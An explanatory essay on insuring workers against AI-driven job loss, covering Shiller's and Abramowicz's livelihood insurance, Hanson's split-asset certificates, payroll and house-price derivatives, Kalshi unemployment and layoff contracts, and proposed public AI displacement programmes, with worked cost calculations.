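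In his 1993 book *Macro Markets*, Shiller proposed international markets in perpetual claims on national incomes and their components. The owner of a claim would receive a tiny fraction of a country's income every year, much as a shareholder receives dividends. Someone who feared a fall in income would sell such a claim. Suppose a bookkeeper agrees to pay an investor 10% of bookkeepers' average income each year, and the investor agrees to pay her a fixed $5,000. While the average is $50,000, the payments cancel out. If it falls to $20,000, she pays $2,000 and gets $5,000. If it rises to $70,000, she pays $2,000 more than she receives, but she is probably earning more by then.

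Money and Banking's *Financial Innovation and Risk Management* (2014) describes the "trill", a perpetual government security that Mark Kamstra and Shiller proposed. It would pay one-trillionth of GDP each year, which for the United States is now a little over $30. Selling trills would protect a worker in an ordinary recession, when GDP and pay fall together. But if AI raised GDP by 20% and halved her pay, she would owe the buyer more just when she earned less. A worker who fears AI would do better to own trills or use a security indexed to pay.

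### Insuring a whole occupation

Shiller's 2003 book, *The New Financial Order*, proposed livelihood insurance. In a 2006 Taipei Times column, he wrote that a private insurer would pay a worker an income whenever average pay in her occupation and region fell substantially, for as long as it stayed low, whereas wage insurance usually stops after about two years. He also argued that the premium would discourage people from entering occupations in danger. That helps a student choosing a career more than a 50-year-old paralegal, who would need to have bought a long-term policy before the price rose.

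Shiller would count everyone who started in an occupation, including those who later left it. Otherwise the index would miss most of the lost income. If half of all translators left the occupation and the other half kept their best clients, the average income of working translators might rise.

His version also tied part of the payment to the policyholder's own income. The law professor Michael Abramowicz argues in *Toward Livelihood Insurance* (2021) that this would bring back adverse selection and moral hazard. He prefers a plain security that pays based only on the group's income. For example, it might pay one dollar for each dollar that restaurant workers' average income falls below 90% of its starting level. If the average dropped from $25,000 to $20,000, the threshold would be $22,500 and each security would pay $2,500. The seller would not need to check anyone's job history or investigate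 a claim.

This simplicity creates basis risk, which would be large in the illustrative scenario. If the 8 million lost jobs all come from occupations that employ 24 million people at $60,000 a year, and displaced workers earn nothing for a year, average income in those occupations falls by a third. A security with a 20% threshold, which Abramowicz considers reasonable, would pay each holder $8,000. If all 24 million held one, the sellers would pay $192 billion, but two-thirds of it would go to people who still had their jobs. The displaced would each get $8,000 instead of the $30,000 that would replace half their pay. They could have bought more cover, but if all 24 million bought enough to receive $30,000, the sellers would pay $720 billion, three times the $240 billion needed to pay only the displaced.

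If the same 8 million job losses were spread evenly across the workforce, average income would fall by only about 5%, and the security would pay nothing.

Abramowicz suggests making the contracts easier to finance by measuring each group's income against everyone else's. Some occupations always do better than others, so the sellers' total payments would be fairly predictable, but they would no longer cover losses that hit most workers together. If AI cut bookkeepers' incomes by 40% and average incomes by 25%, bookkeepers would be only 20% worse off relative to the average. A relative contract covering only losses beyond 20% would pay them nothing, while an ordinary one would pay $12,000 to someone who had earned $60,000. Hendren's advice to leave economy-wide risk out of job-loss policies has the same drawback. Abramowicz replies that people care a lot about their relative income and could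 buy separate cover against a national decline, but the separate cover is the part that is hard to finance.

### A push from the government

Nobody sells livelihood insurance, and Abramowicz doesn't think lack of capital is the main reason. Workers may struggle to see the point of a policy whose payout doesn't depend on their own losses. If a company spent heavily on explaining it, rivals could copy the product and charge less, because it is only a bet on a published number. Knowledge at Wharton's review of Shiller's book also raised the problem that only people farsighted enough to buy the insurance would benefit.

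Abramowicz therefore wants the government to start the market. At a minimum, it would publish the data. Taxpayers would enter an occupation code on their tax returns, and the government would report how incomes in each group changed over the following years, wherever its members ended up working. This would be cheaper and more reliable than a private survey, and it would prevent the conflict of interest in SingularityShield, whose seller planned to calculate its own index.

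The government could also run the market itself, matching workers who want cover with investors willing to sell it. Private exchanges might be subject to gambling and commodities laws that a public one could avoid.

Abramowicz's most ambitious proposal is a temporary subsidy. For each dollar of cover that a worker bought privately, the government might sell her ten more for 7.5 times what the first dollar cost. If $1,000 of private cover cost $50, she could get another $10,000 for $375, paying $425 in total instead of $550. Private sellers would still set the price according to risk, because they would lose their own money if they got it wrong. But the government would make ten-elevenths of the payments. If 24 million workers held $8,000 policies on these terms, it would owe about $175 billion. That might be a good use of public money, but taxpayers would again bear most of the correlated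 risk.

He considers compulsory insurance impractical because workers with safe jobs don't need it, and the rest would have a reason to claim they planned to enter a low-risk occupation such as undertaking, for which cover would be very cheap.

### Splitting an asset in two

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a plan that needs no insurer on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He first defines the disaster precisely and calls it event E. In his example, labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before some date D. Someone then gathers assets, called A, that should keep their value whether or not E happens, such as index funds of shares, bonds and property from around the world.

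The third step is to split A into two claims. Suppose a trustee takes a fund unit worth $100 and issues two certificates for it. The holder of "A if E" gets the unit if E happens by date D. The holder of "A if not E" gets it if date D arrives without E. Exactly one of them will end up with the unit, so owning both certificates is the same as owning the unit. Their prices must therefore add up to its price:

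p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E)

If the certificates sold for $102 together, traders would buy units for $100, have them split, sell both halves and keep $2. They would carry on until the gap closed. If the pair sold for $97, traders would buy both certificates, exchange them for the unit and sell it for $100. (Dividends have to follow the same rule, for instance by staying in the trust until date D.)

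Workers would buy "A if E" and investors would hold "A if not E". If E happens, the workers own the fund units and can sell them to cover living expenses. If it doesn't, the investors own the units and have earned more than ordinary owners because they paid less than full price. As date D approaches, workers move their money into certificates with a later date. They can also sell early if E starts to look likely.

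The main attraction is that the trustee holds the money from the start, so nobody has to find it after the disaster. Investors in catastrophe bonds also pay in advance, but their money must be kept in very safe assets. Under Hanson's plan, it stays in index funds that many of them would own anyway. Someone with $100,000 in such funds could split them, sell the "A if E" part for perhaps $1,000, and give up the funds only if E happened.

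Hanson adds that the ratio of p(A if E) to p(A) would show the public how likely investors thought E was, but this is only roughly right. Leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk, the price of "A if E" is the chance of E multiplied by what A would be worth after E. Suppose the chance is 10%, and the $100 unit would be worth $200 after E and $89 otherwise. "A if E" would then sell for $20, and the ratio would be 20%, twice the chance of E. If investors expect AI to make shares much more valuable, the ratio will exaggerate the danger to jobs.

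### Who gains when workers lose

Whether investors would want to sell this cover depends on what happens to profits. Suppose a worker normally earns $60,000 a year in wages and an investor gets $60,000 a year from capital. The investor promises the worker $20,000 in any year when her occupation collapses, and the worker pays the investor $2,000 in every other year. This price is fair if the collapse comes in one year out of eleven. The trade would affect their incomes as follows.

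| Year | Worker without trade | Worker with trade | Investor without trade | Investor with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $60,000 | $58,000 | $60,000 | $62,000 |
| Displacement, profits rise | $20,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Displacement, slump | $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

If profits rise when workers are displaced, the trade makes both people's incomes steadier. The worker's worst year improves from $20,000 to $40,000, and the investor gives up part of a windfall in return for a little more in ordinary years. She might even accept less than $2,000, because she would pay out only when she was unusually rich, an advantage hurricane insurers don't have. But if displacement comes with a slump, the trade cuts the investor's income to $10,000 when she is already short of money, so she would charge far more than $2,000 or refuse.

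Whether the winners would gain enough also depends on the price of AI. If employers replaced each $60,000 worker in the scenario with a system costing $20,000 a year, they would save $320 billion a year, more than the $240 billion needed to replace half the workers' pay. If AI cost 70% of the human wage, as in one of Fofanah's simulations, they would save only $144 billion. Competition would also lower prices, so some of the savings would go to customers instead of shareholders.

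Past data don't settle which case is more likely. Shiller cites Baxter and Jermann, who argued in 1997 that people should bet heavily against their own country's shares to protect their incomes, which makes sense only if pay and share returns move together. He also cites a 1996 study that found a small negative relationship between the two in the United States. Neither study had data on a technology that replaces workers on a large scale. AI might raise profits at first and then lower them as displaced workers spend less, as *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests.

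People may also trade because they disagree about how likely E is. Hanson thinks most investors consider it unlikely, so they should be willing to sell cover against it cheaply to workers who worry about AI.

### What $300 a year buys

Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about 1% of the wage, or $300 a year. This is correct, but it buys only one year's pay. E is a permanent loss of work for most people, and a worker of 45 would need income for about 20 years. At 3% interest, paying her $30,000 a year for 20 years would take a sum of about $446,000:

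$30,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $446,000

A 1% yearly chance of needing that sum costs about $4,460 a year, or 15% of her wage. For the worker earning $60,000, the two prices are $600 and about $8,900. Investors who expected E to make them rich might charge somewhat less, but the price would still be a large share of most people's pay.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that most people, even well-paid people in rich countries, have no savings to put into such a scheme. Another replied that workers could buy the cover slowly over many years. That would leave them with little protection if E came soon. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy the certificates for their employees, and that cities or regions could buy some for their citizens. A city that bought claims on worldwide assets would be safer than one relying on local taxes after its employers had gone. At $4,460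 a worker, though, covering 500,000 workers would cost a city over $2.2 billion a year.

Hanson's threshold of labour force participation below 10% is also far too extreme for the illustrative scenario. About 170 million Americans, or 61.8% of adults, are in the labour force, and more than 140 million of them would have to leave to reach that threshold. If all 8 million displaced workers in the scenario stopped looking for work, participation would fall only to about 59%. If they kept looking, it wouldn't fall at all, because the labour force includes unemployed people who are looking for work.

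Workers could still sell their certificates if the scenario made E look more likely. A worker who had paid $300 for certificates on $30,000 of assets when E had a 1% chance could sell them for about $1,500, or roughly two and a half weeks' pay, if the chance rose to 5%. She would then have no cover if E happened.

The method could also cover less drastic events. A trustee could split the same fund at 58%, 55% and 50% participation, or use the employment of people aged 25 to 54, as the California bond does. A milder threshold would make the cover cost more, as it does with that bond. Cover at Hanson's threshold is cheap partly because it pays nothing in smaller disasters.

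An event that extreme also raises doubts about enforcement. Another commenter asked why anyone should expect payment if the owners of the machines had taken over the government. The reply was that owners of capital tend to defend property rights, and relying on voters' generosity would be riskier. Hanson's design helps a little because the trustee already holds the assets and only has to record a new owner. But a government facing 140 million people without work would probably tax capital heavily or take over some of it, and workers' certificates would lose value along with everyone else's shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could make society worse in ways that would also hurt insured people. Hanson answered that the harm would be smaller if more people had insurance.

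### Holding shares instead

A worker who expects AI to raise profits can already buy an index fund. She doesn't need a new market, a trustee or a definition of E, and she keeps the money if nothing happens. If she put $300 a year into a fund returning 5%, she would have about $9,900 after 20 years. If AI then doubled the value of her shares, she would have nearly $20,000, about eight months' pay at $30,000 a year. If the doubling came after only one year, she would have about $600.

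Shares therefore work best for people who have already saved a lot. A certificate that pays only after E gives much more protection per dollar, because it pays nothing if the worker keeps her job. Many people would hate losing their whole stake year after year, though. Index funds also have the advantage of covering slow, partial displacement, as long as profits rise with it. A broad fund is probably safer than one that holds only AI companies, since most of the profit may go to firms that use AI well.

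### What happened when people could trade

Investors could first trade directly on American job figures in October 2002, when Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank held two auctions of options on the September payroll count. Participants placed orders worth more than $60 million and created $19 million of contracts, according to Goldman Sachs' *Firms open new frontier in risk management* (2002). Only hedge funds and institutions could take part, according to CNN/Money's *Betting on the economy* (2002).

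The basic option paid $1 if the official figure fell within a stated range. The organisers pooled the bets on all the ranges and divided the pot among the winners, as at a racetrack, so a buyer didn't need to find someone to take the opposite bet. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, compared these markets with surveys of forecasters for 153 releases of economic data. The markets' errors were smaller for all four indicators, but the overall improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

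The options were nearly useless to workers as insurance. Most auctions took place on the morning of the data release, so the options covered only the surprise in that day's number. In the scenario, employers would cut about 333,000 jobs a month for two years. After a few months everyone would expect the next month's cuts, and an option against them would cost almost as much as it paid. Gürkaynak and Wolfers concluded that the market did not offer the protection against recessions that Shiller had in mind.

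The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) later joined Goldman Sachs in running the auctions. In 2008 CME Group announced its own payroll futures, but it listed only one month's contract at a time. Nobody traded them, according to CME Group's *Delisting of Nonfarm Payroll Futures and Options* (2011). HedgeStreet, a website that offered small bets to ordinary consumers, had already stopped listing payroll contracts, as announced in its *Temporary de-listing of Binary Nonfarm Payrolls contracts* (2007). Event contracts on payrolls and unemployment have since returned on prediction markets.

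House-price futures had a better chance, because they covered a loss that millions of people feared and could run for years. CME launched them in May 2006, using price indices Shiller had helped develop. The Cleveland Fed's *Home Price Derivatives* (2007) explained how a homeowner in Boston could sell a future on Boston prices and receive cash if they fell. She would still have basis risk, since a new strip mall might lower prices on her street without affecting the city's average. The Fed expected insurers to solve this by selling policies to thousands of households, so that individual differences would mostly cancel out, and using futures to cover the citywide risk. Insurers could use the same method to turn an occupational index into policies for individual workers, but they would again face adverse selection.

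The market never grew large enough to test this idea. Shiller (2008), in *Derivatives Markets for Home Prices*, reported that the value of outstanding contracts peaked at $109 million in February 2007 and fell to $49 million by November. American households owned about $20 trillion of property, so the November total provided about $2.50 of cover for every million dollars of housing. The crash that followed should have increased demand, but trading was still very limited in 2012, according to Inman (2012). In early 2021, as Abramowicz notes, traders held one contract on New York prices and four on Los Angeles. CME still lists the futures, according to CME Group's *CME Metro Area Housing Index Futures*.

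Contracts on wages could attract millions of worried workers seeking cover but too few people willing to provide it. House-price futures faced a similar imbalance. When the Chicago Board of Trade surveyed potential traders in 1993, it found people who wanted to sell the futures but nobody who wanted to buy them. Shiller argued that buyers would appear once there was a price to attract them, but Fabozzi, Shiller and Tunaru (2020), in *A 30-Year Perspective on Property Derivatives*, still described housing as the world's largest market without a developed derivative. For wages, the natural sellers of cover would be shareholders and employers who expect to profit from AI, and they would have to be willing to give up some of that profit in advance.

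Governments have had a little more success, and several have issued securities linked to GDP, mostly to persuade creditors to accept a debt restructuring. Argentina's 2005 debt exchange included GDP warrants that paid investors extra when the economy grew faster than a set path. Argentina later changed how it calculated GDP, and in 2023 a London court ordered it to pay holders about €1.3 billion over a payment they said it had wrongly withheld. Shiller had warned in the 1990s that countries might misreport their incomes, and suggested having international or private bodies calculate them.

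The US Treasury began selling inflation-indexed bonds in 1997. The public bought few at first, but the Treasury kept selling them, and investors now hold roughly $2 trillion. Only the government could have waited that long for demand to grow. But it would be poorly placed to sell bonds that pay workers more when wages fall, because it raises most of its revenue by taxing wages. It would owe the most in the years when it collected the least, unless it had first moved part of the tax burden onto profits.

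## Prediction markets

Exchanges gave up on payroll futures because nobody traded them, but bets on jobs data have returned in a simpler form. On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi, which opened in 2021, is the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States, and ordinary people can buy its contracts through brokers such as Robinhood. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that trading on federally registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025. The number of contracts listed rose from about 220 in all of 2021 to more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

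### How a contract works

Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a "Yes" contract on unemployment passing 8%, and another offers 40 cents for the "No" side. Kalshi matches them, collects the dollar and holds it. The Yes holder gets the dollar if unemployment passes 8% before the deadline, and otherwise the No holder gets it. Either of them can leave early by selling their contract to someone else. Kalshi charges fees but takes neither side, so people can buy cover only if someone else is willing to sell it.

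In a prediction market, as with a catastrophe bond, the seller puts up the money at the start, so the buyer doesn't have to worry that the seller will run out in a crisis. But the seller has to put up money for each risk separately, which a reinsurer doesn't have to do.

Contracts settle quickly once the official figure is out. One contract paid Yes holders if more than 1.7% of jobs in the information sector ended in layoffs in December 2025. According to Kalshi's *Tech layoffs up in December 2025?* (2026), trading closed at 9:59 a.m. on 3 February, and the exchange paid No holders just after noon.

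The price of a prediction market contract is roughly the chance that traders give the event. If a contract that pays $1 when unemployment passes 8% sells for 60 cents, a buyer who thinks the chance is 70% expects to get back 70 cents on average. But people who fear an event may pay more than the odds justify, as they do for any insurance, so the price can overstate the chance.

### Contracts on unemployment and layoffs

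Most of the labour contracts attract little trading. In March 2026, Kalshi showed $6,408 of trading in a contract on that month's US unemployment rate and $392,404 in one on how high the rate would go in 2026. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) collected daily prices for ten of Kalshi's economic series over more than three years. The recession series had 569 usable days, but the payroll series had none because Kalshi listed the payroll contracts irregularly.

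The contract closest to a bet on mass job losses pays if the official unemployment rate goes above a chosen level at any time before 2030. In June 2026 it cost 75 cents for 7%, 60 cents for 8% and 47 cents for 9%, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*. The difference between the last two prices implies a 13% chance that unemployment peaks between 8% and 9%. These prices are high, given that only three downturns since the Second World War, leaving out the pandemic, have pushed unemployment above 9%.

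The prices may well have fallen since June, because unemployment was down to 4.0% by November. Kalshi's odds of a recession in 2026 dropped from 16% in June to almost zero on 8 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026).

The prices were also unreliable to begin with. In spring 2026, Octagon AI listed a Yes contract at 91 cents for unemployment above 6% but only 88 cents for unemployment above 5%, although the rate can't pass 6% without passing 5%. Buying both Yes and No on the 8% contract cost $1.08, although the pair was certain to pay exactly $1. Gaps like these usually mean that few people are trading.

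Kalshi's busiest labour contract pays if the information sector has more layoffs in 2026 than the 447,000 it had in 2025. It will settle on 1 March 2027. The price implied by Kalshi's payout was about 70 cents in March 2026 and reached 83 cents in April, when traders had put more than $30 million into the market. Chepkova (2026) notes in *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* that this sum was more than Kalshi's Oscars contract had drawn. In May the price was 94.5 cents on Robinhood's *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025*. On 3 June, ClearMarket's *Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?* showed a price of about 89 cents and only $1,600 of trades in the previous day.

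The $30 million includes every trade, even when the same contract changed hands several times, so the cover people held was probably much smaller. Even $30 million of cover would have replaced half the pay of only 1,000 workers for a year.

The wording of the contract matters as much as the price. Kalshi first listed this one with a mistaken threshold of 494,000. According to Solflare's *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?*, Kalshi corrected the figure and promised to pay people who already held contracts on 13 March if the final count landed between the old and new thresholds. A Crypto.com contract of the same name, *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?* (2026), still uses 494,000. If the count is 470,000, the Kalshi contract will pay and the Crypto.com contract won't.

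Neither is a close match for tech workers. The official information sector includes film studios, newspapers and phone companies, but leaves out programmers at banks or consulting firms. The count also includes dismissals unrelated to AI.

### Good forecasts and good cover

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with official data and professional forecasts. Kalshi's unemployment forecasts on the day of the release were off by an average of 0.107 to 0.117 percentage points, depending on how the researchers converted prices into a forecast. Bloomberg's consensus of economists was about as accurate, with an average error of 0.109 points. Kalshi did slightly better than the consensus on headline inflation. Diercks and colleagues note that no other active market forecasts unemployment, and that Kalshi's forecasts update continuously while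 surveys become outdated.

This is a good result for forecasters, but it is little help to a worker deciding whether to buy a contract. The test covers forecasts of the next monthly figure, made at most 50 days ahead. It doesn't show whether 60 cents was a fair price for a contract on something that might happen by 2030, and there is no record of past contracts that long to check.

Diercks and colleagues also found some evidence that prices overstate the odds of higher unemployment, because low unemployment readings came up a little more often than the prices implied. Contracts on extreme outcomes trade rarely, and their prices can be out of date. Macey and Enriques cite a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which cheap contracts paid out substantially less often than their prices implied. A contract that pays out only in a rare disaster would be cheap, so a worker who bought one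 as insurance would probably pay more than it was worth.

### Buying $30,000 of cover

Suppose a worker earning $60,000 a year wants $30,000, half a year's pay, if AI causes mass unemployment. At the June price, she would pay $18,000 for 30,000 contracts on unemployment passing 8%. That is 30% of her pre-tax salary, all due upfront.

If unemployment passes 8%, she gets $30,000 and is $12,000 ahead, whether or not she has lost her job. If she loses her job and the rate never gets above 6%, she also loses her $18,000. She could limit her loss by selling the contracts early, since they would probably gain value if unemployment rose to 6% quickly. But if the rate was still 6% in late 2029, the contracts would be nearly worthless.

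She could reduce the risk of just missing the threshold by buying 10,000 contracts at each of three levels. At the June prices, the contracts would cost $18,200 and pay $10,000 above 7%, $20,000 above 8% and $30,000 above 9%.

Unemployment can fall because people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026, and no choice of threshold would fix that problem. The national rate can also hide local losses. Traders Union notes that the Portland area lost 32,600 jobs in the year to March 2026, while employment in most American cities barely changed.

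To cover the illustrative scenario's $240 billion at 60 cents per dollar of payout, sellers would have to lock up $96 billion, nearly four times the value of all trading on federally registered prediction markets in 2025. The 8 million workers would pay the other $144 billion. If 1.5 million of them found jobs or stopped looking, unemployment would not pass 8%, and the sellers would keep the workers' $144 billion.

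Even this assumes that only the people who will lose their jobs buy cover, but nobody knows in advance who they are. If all 166 million employed Americans bought the same contracts, the payout would be about $5 trillion and the sellers' share about $2 trillion.

### When everybody expects it

Cover was much cheaper a few months earlier on at least one exchange. In December 2025, *Hedging Recession Risk, Job Losses* (Torres, 2025) suggested contracts on ForecastEx, an exchange affiliated with Interactive Brokers, the broker Torres writes for. Bids were 9 cents for unemployment above 4.7% in December 2026 and 2 cents for unemployment above 5.2%, so $30,000 of cover would have cost $2,700 or $600. With unemployment at 4.0% in November, both contracts will almost certainly pay nothing. That doesn't make them a bad purchase, since people buy fire insurance every year and turn out not to need it.

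A payout of $30,000 is worth less to her as the price rises, because she has paid for more of it herself. If the price is p, she is better off by $30,000 × (1 − p) when the event happens. To come out a full $30,000 ahead, she has to buy more contracts, at a total cost of

$30,000 × p ÷ (1 − p)

| Price per contract | Cost of a $30,000 payout | Gain after that cost | Cost of gaining a full $30,000 |
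|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $600 | $29,400 | about $610 |
| 9 cents | $2,700 | $27,300 | about $2,970 |
| 30 cents | $9,000 | $21,000 | about $12,900 |
| 60 cents | $18,000 | $12,000 | $45,000 |
| 90 cents | $27,000 | $3,000 | $270,000 |

If a contract that pays $1 in the event of mass layoffs already costs 90 cents, a worker would do better to keep her money in a savings account, even though the price is fair. Insurance moves money from people who avoid a loss to people who suffer one, so it can do little once everyone expects the same loss. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, in which news can make people worse off by arriving before they have insured against the outcome.

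The same thing happens when an annual job-loss policy comes up for renewal or a catastrophe bond expires. A contract that runs for several years helps people who bought it early. A worker who had paid 20 cents for the 8% contract could have sold it for 60 cents in June, turning $6,000 into $18,000 before she lost her job. But the accuracy that makes these markets useful to the Federal Reserve also gives workers less time to buy at a low price, because prices react to bad news within hours.

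### Money that sits and waits

Few contracts run long enough to protect a career, and most settle on the next monthly figure. The exceptions include the unemployment contract that ends in January 2030 and one on productivity growth that runs to 2031 (EconoTimes, *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year*, 2026).

Buyers on both sides of a long contract give up interest while they wait. At 3.1% a year, the rate states pay on federal loans, 60 cents invested in June 2026 would grow to about 67 cents by January 2030, and 40 cents to about 44.5. Yes at 60 cents is therefore worth buying only for someone who puts the chance above about 67%, and No at 40 cents only for someone who puts it below about 55%. People whose estimates fall in between have no reason to trade. An exchange can shrink this gap by paying interest on the money it holds.

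Prices for extreme events also stay too high because traders give up interest on the money they bet. In Octagon AI's list, a No contract on unemployment passing 20% cost 98 cents. Even a trader who was certain it wouldn't happen would earn 2 cents over more than three years, less than a savings account would pay. Because traders had so little reason to bet against it, a Yes contract cost 13 cents. A worker who wanted $30,000 of cover against Depression-level unemployment would have paid $3,900. Hanson's plan to split index funds into two claims avoids much of this cost, because the money stays invested in shares.

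Position limits matter more to large buyers and sellers than to workers. Diercks and colleagues put Kalshi's maximum exposure at $7 million per market, so supplying $96 billion would take nearly 14,000 sellers, each at the limit. If a company selling job-loss policies tried to protect itself by spending $7 million on contracts at 60 cents each, it would get back $11.7 million if they paid out. That would cover payments of $30,000 each to fewer than 400 customers.

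### People who know about the layoffs

People planning layoffs have an advantage in betting on them. Kalshi's rules for its tech layoffs contracts bar staff of the agencies that publish the data, and anyone with important nonpublic information, from betting. In June 2026, Kalshi decided to require employment information for some bets as a precaution (Washenko, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, 2026).

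In April 2026, prosecutors brought the first American criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market, against an Army master sergeant accused of using classified information. A month later they charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million betting on the company's unreleased search rankings.

Insiders pose little threat to a contract on national unemployment, because even 10,000 dismissals at one firm would change the rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They pose a much bigger threat to a contract on whether a particular firm will cut 1,000 jobs this year, which is the contract its staff would most like to buy. Managers could buy it too and then make the cuts. Sellers would charge for that risk, so staff would pay more. The rule against trading on private information could also exclude the workers who need cover most, such as a claims handler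 who has heard in a confidential meeting that an AI system is about to replace her team.

Macey and Enriques would let people trade on information they hold lawfully, because those trades make prices more accurate, but would bar exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome traders can control. They compare such contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which the law prohibits because the buyer would gain from the death and lose nothing. A worker would lose from her own layoff, but an exchange sells to anyone, without checking whether the buyer has anything to lose. So the more closely a contract matches one worker's loss, the easier it is for someone else to abuse.

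### Legal standing in late 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures, oversees Kalshi. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules for deciding whether an event contract is against the public interest. A House committee is investigating insider trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket.

Legal challenges from states are a separate problem. Critics see prediction markets as a form of gambling, and Kalshi faced criminal charges in Utah by late October, according to *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026). This uncertainty matters more for insurance than for a bet on a single game, because a worker who buys protection until 2030 needs the exchange to keep operating where she lives. If it stops, she may have to sell at a bad time.

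### Would deeper markets help?

Kalshi argues that its contracts are already useful as insurance, mainly for small firms. Gouker describes its example of a property manager in the ski town of Big Sky, Montana, who bet against the resort opening before 22 November. If the snow came late, his winnings would make up for some of the lost bookings. This hedge is sensible because the contract pays out on the same event that costs him money, the risk lasts a few weeks, and plenty of people might take the other side.

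A tool called Blanket tries to find such matches automatically. A business owner types in a worry, such as fuel prices or a warm winter, and an AI model suggests Kalshi contracts that would pay if it came true (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk*). Blanket doesn't place any trades. When nothing fits, it reports this and shows the nearest contracts, and Kalshi can use these failed searches to decide what to list next.

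A contract on the national unemployment rate would probably not match the losses of a café that depends on the staff of a nearby insurance office, because the rate could stay low while the office laid off its workers. The office's managers could abuse a contract on that office alone.

Contracts on whole occupations might be a reasonable compromise. Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes using the employment and wage figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every year for about 830 occupations. The method behind the figures is stable, and no trader could change the number of bookkeepers in the country by much. A contract on bookkeeping jobs would match a bookkeeper's loss far better than one on national unemployment, but she would have to wait for the yearly figures before getting any money.

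The essay mainly argues that market prices at one, two and five years would help students choose careers and governments plan retraining, since both now have to guess which jobs will last. Students and governments would benefit even if workers bought nothing. The same prices could even hurt workers, since a price that leads a student to avoid bookkeeping also makes cover more expensive for bookkeepers.

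Such markets don't exist yet because traders avoid markets that have no other traders. Empiricrafting proposes that AI companies, other technology firms and donors solve this by paying people to post offers, or by putting up money on both sides themselves. One reader objected that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that looked certain but added no new information.

Sponsors that expect to profit from AI could also sell the cover themselves, by buying No contracts on mass unemployment. But if workers paid 60 cents for each $1 Yes contract, a company that put up $100 million would support a total payout of $250 million, or $30,000 each for about 8,300 people. The workers would have paid $150 million of that total.

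## Public programmes that start when displacement rises

Even if nobody is willing to sell workers cover on a prediction market, a government can provide it by passing a law now that pays them once displacement exceeds a set level. Academics, politicians and AI companies proposed several such programmes in 2025 and 2026. Many of these programmes would raise money by taxing AI or owning part of it, so that their funding grows as more jobs are lost.

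### What the proposals would pay

*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (AI Frontiers, 2025) proposes AI Displacement Insurance, which would work much like unemployment insurance. All workers, including freelancers, would have to contribute, and companies that used a lot of AI would pay extra. Benefits would depend on a worker's previous pay, chance of finding another job and need for retraining. Anyone who earned more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay some of the benefits. These repayments would raise very little, since few people who lose a $60,000 job earn that much that soon.

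Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania and a member of an advisory board at the AI company Anthropic, proposes two programmes in *Resilient by Design* (2025). AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did for workers displaced by trade. The Digital Dividend would be a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could increase if jobs stayed scarce.

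Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Payments to Americans would start after a sustained fall in labour force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected industries, or a jump in productivity from AI without matching job growth. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance.

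Two companies that sell AI have published plans too. Anthropic (2026) proposes different measures at different unemployment rates. At about 5%, it favours wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer, and people who had used up their benefits or couldn't find a first job would get monthly payments. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, benefits would last even longer, but the amount would move towards being the same for everybody.

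OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand once disruption passed preset thresholds, which it doesn't specify. According to The Decoder, the support would end when conditions stabilised. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas early and exploratory.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in August, would fund jobs instead of cash payments. AI companies would pay a tax, and a new Work Protection Administration would spend it on grants to states, cities, schools and charities that hire people for work such as childcare and construction. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the tax would start at 2% of the value of the tokens a company processes or 3% of its AI sales, whichever raises more. Tokens are the small units of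 text in which AI companies measure use. The rates would rise once unemployment passes 5%.

| Proposal | What starts it | What people get | Where the money comes from | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Displacement Insurance | Losing a job to AI | Cash, retraining, career advice | Workers' contributions, charges on AI use | Varies by worker |
| AI Adjustment Insurance and Digital Dividend | Losing a job to AI for the insurance, nothing for the dividend | Longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, plus cash for all | Tax on the digital sector for the dividend | Limited for the insurance, open-ended for the dividend |
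| AI Dividend | Falling participation, squeezed wages, or productivity outrunning jobs | Cash payments, money for training | Token tax, stakes in AI firms, changes to business taxes | No stated end |
| Anthropic's tiers | Unemployment near 5%, near 10%, or above past peaks | More income support at each tier | Perhaps taxes on capital, consumption or AI use | Longer at each tier |
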